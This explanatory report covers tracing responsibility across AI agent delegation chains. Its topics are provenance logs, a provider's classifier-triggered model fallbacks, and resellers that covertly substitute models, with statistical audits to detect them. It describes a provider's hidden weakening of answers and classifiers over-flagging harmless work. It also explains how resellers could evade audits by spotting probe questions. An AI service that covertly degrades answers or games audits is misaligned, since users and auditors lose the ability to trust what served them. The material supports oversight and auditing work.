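# Tracing which AI model acted when agents delegate to other agents

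## What a trace of an agent chain has to show

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and takes actions, such as calling tools or sending messages. Agents can pass parts of a task to other agents, which may run on other companies' computers and use other companies' models. Tracing means working back from an action to the model, the software and the people behind it, usually because something has gone wrong. The problem can be with an ordinary purchase, since many consumers now use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots to find deals and buy things, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

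*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In one of its examples, a user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. She gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. She wants a refund but cannot tell whether her own agent, the agency's or the airline's is at fault.

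### The parties in the chain

The user is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. The agency's agent and the airline's agent are sub-agents, meaning that another agent called them. The label depends on an agent's position in the chain, so the same airline agent would not be a sub-agent if a traveler messaged it directly.

Each agent has an operator, the person or company that runs it and controls its keys and settings. Here the operators are the agency, the airline and whichever company hosts the user's own agent. Agents also call tools, which are programs they can reach directly, such as a file system or a fare calculator, and services, which are remote systems such as the airline's reservation database. Each agent's language model runs on the servers of a company called the model provider. The operator asks the provider for a model by name (the requested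 model), but the model that produces the answer (the served model) may be different.

A delegation chain is the whole sequence from the person who gave the task to the action at the end, and each handover in it is a hop. The flight example has three hops, from the user to her agent, from her agent to the agency's agent, and from the agency's agent to the airline's. An action's provenance is the record of where it came from and what it passed through.

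### Five questions inside "who did this?"

The user's complaint contains several questions that people often run together:

1. Which model produced the action?
2. Which running agent sent it?
3. Who operated that agent?
4. Who authorized it?
5. Whose error caused the harm?

Even if the airline can prove which model wrote the purchase request, that may not narrow down which agent was responsible, because all three agents could be calling the same model from the same provider. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that two deployments of the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) have the same identity as models, however differently they behave. The paper distinguishes the model from the configured agent, which has its own instructions, tools and credentials, and from the running process. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. If the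 agency had fifty copies of its agent working that afternoon and one of them mangled the request, the name of the software would not identify which copy did it.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that standards engineers were still working on this question at a recent IETF meeting, where one discussion was about how identifying a piece of software differs from identifying one instance of it.

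Knowing the operator is not enough to identify which agent acted, either. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call services, while only 21.9% treat each agent as a separate identity. If the agency's agents share a key, the airline can see that the agency called but not which agent did. Conversely, a record can identify the exact running process but not its operator, if nobody kept a register connecting the two.

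As Flanagan points out, knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether it should have been allowed to make it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls in which every hop carries a valid identity but nothing ties the final action to a task that a human authorized. In the flight case, the agency's agent might log in to the airline with the agency's credentials. The airline then sees a business customer in good standing buying a business-class seat, but receives nothing showing that the request was for a cheap flight.

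The permission of the business an agent deals with also counts, along with the user's. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced a ban on AI agents booking for travelers. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the new contract clause, which covers software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Even a perfect record of the user's consent would not show what the airline allowed.

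Even if the user knows the model, the running agent, the operator and the authorization, she still cannot tell whom to blame. Her own agent may have dropped the word "cheap" when it wrote to the agency, in which case the airline's agent did what the request asked. Or her agent may have passed the word on, and the agency's agent ignored it. Or the airline's agent may have received a correct request for the lowest economy fare and picked the wrong fare code. In all three cases, the same airline agent, running the same model for the same operator, sends the same purchase to the reservation system. The user can tell the cases apart only from the content of the messages at each hop. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agent systems, partly addresses this by requiring each log entry to name separately the agent that selected an action and the agent that carried it out.

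### Why provenance does not assign responsibility

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general data model for provenance called *PROV-DM*. It defines provenance as information that people can use to assess a thing's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Provenance is therefore an input to a judgment, and the model's treatment of delegation makes this explicit. LinkML's *Class: Delegation*, which reproduces the vocabulary, gives the example of a student acting on behalf of a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way for what the student did, but by design, the record does not specify who bears the responsibility or to what degree.

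*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) assigns degrees of accountability by giving each handover a number α between 0 and 1 for how much of the decision the agent passes on. An agent's share is the fraction of the decision that reached it, multiplied by the proportion it kept. If the user's agent passes on 0.8 of the decision and the agency's agent passes on half of what it received, the agency's agent has a share of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the airline's agent has the other 0.4. The paper includes a lemma that the sub-agents' shares sum to one, but under its formula they sum to the first α, here 0.8. The remaining 0.2 belongs to the user's own agent.

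That slip is easy to fix. The larger problem is that no log contains the 0.8 or the 0.5. Someone has to choose them, so the division of blame comes from a rule that person adds to the trace. Once chosen, the numbers give the same shares in all three histories of the flight, including the one in which the airline's agent made the only mistake.

A contract can add a different rule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) doubts that a user can reasonably audit a sub-agent many hops away. It proposes points in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for new authorization. Under such a term, the user could claim her refund from the operator of her own agent without knowing where the error occurred. The firms would still need the trace to divide the cost among themselves, so the proposal includes an unalterable record of who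 delegated what to whom.

### Whom the evidence asks one to trust

Evidence about a chain comes in several kinds. They can be ranked by whom a skeptical reader has to believe, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | In the flight case | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Her agent's explanation of how the booking went | The agent under suspicion |
| The operator's log | The agency's record of messages in and out | The agency, which may owe the refund |
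| The receiving service's log | The reservation system's record of the purchase request | The airline |
| A signed attestation | A signed statement of which software ran and what it sent | The holder of the signing key, and anyone who vouched for the machine |
| A transparency log | A receipt showing that the statement existed by a certain time | The log's operator, or several log operators not to collude |

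The lower part of this ranking follows Kühlewind and Birkholz, who give the agent no trust and the store of audit records only partial trust, because records from the services can contradict it. A service's log describes the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports having sent. This advantage is smaller in the flight case because the airline runs both the reservation system and the last agent in the chain, so its log is independent evidence about the agency but not about the airline itself.

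Operators' logs also vary in quality. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade them on four levels: no protection; append-only; hash-chained, where each entry depends on a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing one entry breaks the later links; and signed, so that outsiders can check them without relying on the original system. Of the existing approaches they surveyed, only two had any protection against silent editing. Computing time hardly justifies this lack of protection. They describe a test of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against policy and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. However, Aegis recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation above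 it.

An attestation is a signed statement about what ran or what was done, which others can check. The signature shows who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Whether the statement is true depends on where it came from. Some attestations rest on evidence about the machine that a separate verifier has examined. Others contain only the agent's own claims, and these belong near the bottom of the table despite the signature.

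A transparency log is a public or shared append-only record that makes later deletion or alteration detectable. Web security already uses such logs for the certificates that identify websites. The logs expose false certificates to people with an interest in noticing them, but, as *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) states, they do not prevent anyone from issuing one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to signed statements about supply chains in general. If the airline registered a false statement about its agent, the log would not make the statement true, but the airline could not later deny having made it.

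Few deployed systems produce the stronger kinds of evidence. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for signed delegation records, cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey in which one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

### How coverage falls with length

A complete trace needs a usable record at every hop. If each hop leaves one with probability c, independently of the others, a chain of n hops has a complete trace with probability c^n. At 95% per hop, the three-hop flight can be traced from end to end 86% of the time, a five-hop chain 77% and a ten-hop chain 60%. At 90% per hop, a five-hop chain can be traced 59% of the time. A 95% chance of a complete trace over five hops requires about 99% at each hop.

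Real gaps are not independent, because each company decides how to log, and a company that runs all its agents on one shared key loses track of them at every hop it handles. If a single company runs all five hops of a chain, and 95% of such companies record everything while the rest record nothing, then 95% of the chains are complete, rather than the 77% that independent gaps would give. For an average coverage of 95%, the true figure for five hops can lie between 75%, if no two gaps fall in the same chain, and 95%, if they always fall together. For an average coverage of 90%, the range is 50% to 90%. The simple formula is therefore close to the pessimistic end.

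When the same number of missing records is concentrated in fewer chains, each broken chain is harder to reconstruct. If each hop has an independent 95% chance of being recorded, a broken five-hop chain lacks 1.1 records on average, and an investigator can often infer a single missing record from those on either side. In the all-or-nothing case, a broken chain lacks all five records.

The gaps may also be concentrated in the cases that lead to disputes. Suppose the 5% of companies that record nothing are careless in other ways too, and cause half of all disputes. A survey of ordinary traffic would show 95% coverage, but investigators would find a trace in only half of their cases. Better logging at the careful companies would not change that.

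Nian and colleagues regard missing logs as a structural feature of chains that cross company lines, since each vendor may hold only part of the trace. As a fallback, they report a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's wording so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote each passage. It assigned 82–87% of the text units correctly under normal conditions. With all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to 21–25%, compared with at most about 4% for the methods they compared it with. This gives some help to an investigator who has no other evidence, but much less than a log would.

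The value of c also differs from question to question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every call between agents leave a record of the caller, the agent called, the authorization, the skill used, the time and the outcome. This list has no field for the model, and neither does the one in *SARC*. A company could follow either list at every hop and have 100% coverage on which agent called which, but none on which model was behind each call. Nian and colleagues prove a version of this for compliance rules. If a rule depends on a field that every relevant record omits, no amount of logging can establish whether anyone broke it.

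### Comparing one scheme with another

Tracing agents is a new case of an old problem. Manufacturers have tried to trace metal to its source, food companies to trace contaminated lots, and software firms to list their products' components in a machine-readable software bill of materials (SBOM). In physical supply chains, people group suppliers into tiers, counted back from the final seller, and look for chokepoints, which are stages where a few firms handle most of the chain's supply.

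All of these, including agents, can be compared by asking what goes into the record, how far along the chain it reaches, who pays for it, and how people game it. A scheme can do well on one question and badly on another. An airline might keep excellent records of its own agent but none of what happens outside the company, or a provider might sign a record naming the requested model after serving a cheaper one.

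A detailed trace can expose a user's private information. Flanagan describes a traveler who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A record detailed enough to prove what she asked for would contain all of this, and the companies along the chain could hold it.

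## When the provider switches models during a task: Claude Fable 5

The model behind an agent can change partway through a task, even with only one agent and one provider. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with this behavior built in. Fable was the most capable model the company had released to the general public, and it feared that people could use Fable for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so Anthropic ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect possible misuse, on every request. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The same applied to suspected distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened.

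Another safeguard, which applied without notice to users, covered requests about "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large language models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the passage describing it from Fable's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Fable would still handle these requests but give weaker answers. Anthropic could weaken them by rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal signals in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small part of the model. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Distillation requests went to Opus openly from the start, although WinBuzzer and others described this safeguard as a measure against distillation.

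Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. The June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an ordinary classifier that routes these requests to an Opus model.

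The hidden version would have been harder to trace than a change of model. Otsuka and colleagues define a model by its weights, so by their definition Fable with a steering vector is still Fable. A record naming Fable would have been accurate, and an investigator would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic had weakened the answer.

### How a switch appears in the API

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that content the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. If an agent opens a web page about malware, that page might cause it to finish its task on Opus, even if no person has seen the page.

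Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off, and a label shows which model answered. Developers who call the model through the API, the interface for other programs, get a refusal instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that this refusal arrives with an HTTP success code, so monitoring software that counts errors will miss it. The response has a `stop_reason` of "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio".

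To get an answer anyway, the developer can add a `fallbacks` list of up to three models to the request. If a classifier blocks the requested model, Anthropic's servers try the listed models in order within the same call. They do not do this when a server is overloaded or the requested model's usage limit is exceeded. A July 2026 version of the feature also accepts the word "default", which lets Anthropic pick the fallback model according to the category. Anthropic does not publish these choices in its API's model listings, so the customer must check the response to see which model answered.

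Suppose the booking agency from the flight example asks its agent to look for security holes in the agency's own website. A shortened response could look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "content": [
    {"type": "fallback",
     "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"},
     "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"},
     "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"}},
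    {"type": "text", "text": "The login page has two flaws."}
  ],
  "usage": {
    "iterations": [
      {"type": "message", "model": "claude-fable-5",
       "output_tokens": 0},
      {"type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
       "output_tokens": 180}
    ]
  }
}
```

The top-level `model` field names the model that served the response. The fallback block shows where one model took over from another and why. The `iterations` list records how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model produced in each attempt. Fable produced none, and Opus wrote the whole answer.

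The agency's own log may contain none of this, because many programs record the name of the model they requested, which here is Fable. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in their developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that analytics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

A log of only the fallback blocks also misses some calls. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic sends later requests in the conversation straight to the model that took over. No model refuses on those turns, so the responses have no fallback block. If Fable answers the first of three calls, a classifier blocks the second so that Opus answers it, and the third goes straight to Opus, a log of requested models is wrong about the last two calls. A count of fallback blocks misses the third. The `iterations` list shows that Opus answered both.

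Streaming, in which the answer arrives piece by piece, can also cause misattribution. The opening message names Fable as the model. If the block comes after Fable has begun to write, Opus continues from the partial text. A program that saves the model name from the opening message will then attribute the whole answer to Fable, including the part Opus wrote.

Bricken and colleagues note that in a chain of agents, only the agent whose request is blocked moves to Opus, while the others stay on Fable. The `fallbacks` setting also does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs, so a developer who forgets to set it there gets refusals from the sub-agents. One task can therefore contain answers from Fable, answers from Opus and refusals, even when every request is for the same model.

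### What outside testers had to work out

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. That average is a poor guide to long agent runs, because each call is another chance of a block. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance, a switch would occur in about 5% of 50-call sessions and 39% of 500-call sessions. In practice, blocks cluster by subject, so an agent doing security work would be blocked far more often than one booking flights.

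How often Fable fell back to another model varied widely between tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects results from several independent evaluators. Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back during about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at the coding test Terminal-Bench switched to Opus partway through.

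Evaluators who ran Fable inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could not tell from the answers when the model had switched. Claude Code logged each switch as a separate event, so they had to search the log to work out which model had done which task. After separating the tasks, Agents' Last Exam reported a pass rate of 22.8% for those Fable completed itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure the difference between the models. Claude Code with Opus alone scored 15.8% on the test.

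Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable got 93.18% when Opus's answers to the blocked questions counted, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over many subjects can therefore hide that another model, or none, answered many of the questions in one subject.

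*Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, now records both the requested and the served model for every response and counts the switches for each test item, including those by sub-agents. Testers can also set Inspect to report a refusal as an error. Otherwise, a refused task usually scores zero and looks like one the model tried and failed.

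### Changes through autumn 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests.

*Fable 5 is back*, a retest by the evaluation company Mercor, reports that the model's score on diagnosing faults from a running system's data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, which Mercor attributes to the added safeguards. On a separate set of 480 office-type agent tasks, the number solved fell only from 246 to 243. The service logged as "Fable 5" therefore differed noticeably between June and July. None of the response fields above gives the classifier version, so an investigator would also need the date.

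In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. By then the fallback for biology was a newer model, Opus 5. Fable 5.1 followed in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), with the same kind of switching. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that the Opus models had by then acquired fallbacks of their own, so the served model depended on both the requested model and the subject:

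| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier LLM development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model in the apps; no recommended fallback in the API |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch | Blocked |

Notices of a switch improved over the same months. At launch, a streamed answer carried no fallback event if the switch happened before Fable had written anything, and the fallback block did not give a reason. By autumn, the block came first in such a stream and included the category that had triggered the switch.

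### The dispute over labels

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is more useful than a refusal, and that broad classifiers let it release Fable sooner. It deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. For biology, it estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding one safeguard. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it argued that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one could be narrower and ship quickly with few false alarms. The argument has some merit, since an attacker can see at once from a label which wording got past the classifier. But Anthropic had accepted that risk for cyberattacks and biological weapons from the first day, and it is hard to see why chip design needed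 more secrecy. The company also announced a visible replacement within two days, although it warned of more false alarms.

Users wanted the label because they could not otherwise tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Ball wrote that the hidden safeguard "could silently damage all sorts of work", including some of his own. An engineer who got bad advice on a training system might spend days looking for a fault in the wrong place. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters and asked why AI research did not have a visible filter too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, similarly argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but made a serious mistake in hiding the restriction. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category, so a label would not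 have resolved his objection.

Labeling every response adds little work for the provider. Anthropic charges each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it, so it already needs the `iterations` list to calculate the bill. The customer still has to trust that the provider's list is accurate, and a dishonest reseller could change the model name before passing the response on.

### Gateways and automatic routers

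Other companies' software also switches models, often to keep a service running or to save money. OpenRouter offers many providers' models through one interface and accepts the same `fallbacks` setting as Anthropic, but OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* specifies that OpenRouter does the switching itself, and that rate limits and downtime trigger it as well as refusals. A developer who runs the same code through OpenRouter may get a different model during an outage, when Anthropic would have returned an error, so a switch in the log is no longer evidence that a safety classifier flagged the request.

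Cloudflare offers a gateway that sends a request to the next model on the customer's list if the first one fails. A response header, `cf-aig-step`, shows which step on the list succeeded, but a program that saves only the answer loses the header. An investigator also needs the list as it stood that day to match the step to a model name.

Both of these features respond to a failure. A router that chooses by cost estimates how hard a request is and sends the easy ones to a cheaper model. It decides before any model has tried to answer, so there is no refusal or error to record. As with the later turns of a Fable conversation that has already moved to Opus, only a served-model field can reveal the choice. If the router reports only its own product name, the customer cannot tell whether a bad answer came from the expensive model or the cheap one.

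## Resold and relabelled models, and how to test them

Anthropic discloses when Fable hands a request to another model, but some resellers appear to serve a different model from the one they advertise, without telling the customer.

### Seventeen unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models and tested three in depth. They call these services shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access through its own accounts, gets around the official provider's regional restrictions, and does not disclose where it sends requests. The definition excludes routers such as OpenRouter, which document their routes.

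To find the resellers, the researchers searched the code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences for projects that kept an official model's name but replaced the official web address. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found more resellers and more papers, bringing the total to 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services, so a customer who traced a bad answer to the reseller would usually have found no company behind it.

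The researchers tested three popular resellers, labelled A, E and H in the paper, that offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models at each, or 24 endpoints, between September and December 2025. They put the same questions to the official services with the same settings and averaged three runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical licensing questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through each reseller. On a legal test, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. Other endpoints came close to the originals, and on mathematics and science questions reseller E scored only 2.6 points lower on average.

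The researchers then used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of queries and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right model but unusually poorly. Reseller H's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, although H charged 9% more than OpenAI did. On six endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At the 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so errors in the tool are unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

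It is less certain which models the resellers used instead. The "GPT-5" sold by resellers A and E resembled GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, but scored just 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small would probably have done much worse. LLMmap can only pick from the models in its database, which may not have included the true source. In four of the eleven mismatches, the match was a larger or newer model of the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would not obviously save a reseller money.

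Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost the most accuracy, passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. If so, a record of the model's name could be correct but omit the cause of the bad answers, as with Fable's hidden safeguard.

### Composer 2's unnamed base model

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post described it as "frontier-level" for coding and did not mention that it started from another company's model.

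A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet, and found this model identifier in a request: `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere makes Cursor. Kimi K2.5 is a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for others to download and build on, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training.

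Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection. In a March 20 post reproduced by Dataconomy, he said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot replied that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorized commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on internal tests. Cursor's next announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, named Kimi from the start.

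Cursor's customers asked for Composer 2 and got it. Otsuka and colleagues would count it as a different model from Kimi because Cursor's training changed the weights, so Cursor had not swapped one model for another. But customers did not have the model's history, which matters to a company with rules about Chinese suppliers or to an investigator who suspects that a fault began in the base model. Recording the requested and served models would not have revealed this history, since both fields would correctly contain "Composer 2".

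Fynn was also lucky that this kind of interception worked, because Cursor had blocked it with its previous model and soon blocked it again. A reseller's customers could not use the method, because the request to the real source leaves from the reseller's own server.

### Testing a model from outside

Customers who cannot see that request have only the answers to go on. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the problem as a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, which the auditor assumes until the evidence contradicts it, is that the provider is honest. For every prompt x, each possible answer y is then as likely to come from the service as from the claimed model:

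P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

The test has four steps:

1. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the service, often several times each, because models choose their words partly at random.
2. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the claimed model.
3. The auditor calculates a distance between the two samples.
4. The auditor mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new groups, and calculates the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

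One such two-sample test, model equality testing, measures the overlap between two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the service's answers and the reference answers is the average overlap between pairs of service answers, plus the average between pairs of reference answers, minus twice the average between a service answer and a reference answer. Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but a service answer and a reference answer match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

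The 5% cutoff sets the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of accusing an honest provider. The test's power, or its chance of catching a dishonest provider, depends on how much the substitute differs from the advertised model, how often the provider uses it and how many answers the auditor collects.

Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing had very low power against a subtle substitution, in which a provider saves money by running a quantized copy of a model, which stores its weights at lower precision. When quantized copies wrote 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would falsely flag an honest provider. Text classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, since an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the reply.

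A provider can also cheat selectively. If it recognizes a well-known benchmark question, it can send that question to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

### Why honest providers fail such tests

Two honest providers running the same weights can give different answers. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice, sent 100 prompts to several services and ran the same models themselves. The services' answers never exactly matched those from their own runs.

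Rounding is one cause. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the total. If a machine rounds every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 and 0.4 gives 1, and adding 10 gives 11, but starting with 10 and adding 0.4 twice gives 10. In a language model, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

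Settings have larger effects. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Providers may also penalize repetition or add their own instructions to every prompt, usually without documenting it. If a test compares the service with only one configuration, any of these choices can look like a different model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by testing against a whole set of legitimate configurations. Their October 2026 method runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising the model finds it. A token's surprisal s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Subtracting the surprisal that the model would expect at that position, H, and adding up the differences over the answer gives a total, which the method divides by its standard deviation:

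z = Σ(s − H) / √V

V is the sum of the variances at each position. A high z means the claimed model would have been unlikely to write the text.

A provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model affects only the answers it generates. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's z scores sum to roughly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on that count, the researchers generated answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations and used the configuration that produced the most outliers. For example, an audit of 200 requests for short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B flags the provider if more than seven answers score above 3.

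Across 26 ordinary services that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including model equality testing, had no power on short answers when the researchers calibrated them against the same range of configurations. The results for Qwen3.8-27B depended heavily on the substitute:

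| Substitute, used for 10% of calls | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

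Detection was weakest for long answers from the developer's own copy of the previous release. In that case, raising the substitution rate to 25% and the number of requests to 400 brought the power to only 7%.

The 6.9% figure also leaves out ten services with unusual settings. One of them, which adds its own instructions to prompts, failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, but these failures do not show that it used the wrong model. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights. Outsiders do not have the weights for Claude or GPT, so they cannot use the audit to check a reseller's claim to be serving either one.

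### Substitution partway through a conversation

A reseller has a financial reason to wait before switching to a cheaper model. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every call, so later calls cost more. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) calculates that using the genuine model for the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation and a cheaper one for the rest would save the reseller 52–61% of the bill.

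A substitute model is harder to spot when it takes over partway through a conversation, because it imitates the earlier turns. Tian used a classifier that recognizes models by their writing style to detect Claude Haiku posing as the more expensive Claude Sonnet. The classifier detected 87% of Haiku's replies when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54% when Haiku took over from Sonnet.

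Some auditors ask for random numbers instead, because models differ in which numbers they pick most often. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses such questions to estimate the share of traffic that a reseller diverts. In Tian's experiments, random-number questions and similar probes detected every substitute, even after a handover. However, a long conversation can change which numbers a model picks. The open model Gemma usually chose 3 as its random digit in a new conversation and 7 in a long one. When the reference answers came from new conversations, the random-number test flagged the genuine Sonnet as a substitute in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

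Resellers can also learn to recognize these questions. Tian's simple classifier identified 98% of probes of several common kinds and mistook 1% of ordinary requests for probes, so a reseller could send the probes to the genuine model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which look more like normal use. Tian's classifier failed to recognize these until it was given an example.

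Tian's own test, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the reseller's reply among the official ones by how typical each is of the claimed model. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The test combines the ranks from several turns. On Sonnet and a GPT model, it flagged 5.6% of honest conversations and detected 81% of substitutions after four turns, at a cost of about 45 cents for Sonnet. It works for closed models but requires official access, which customers of unofficial resellers often lack.

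### Finding the one bad call

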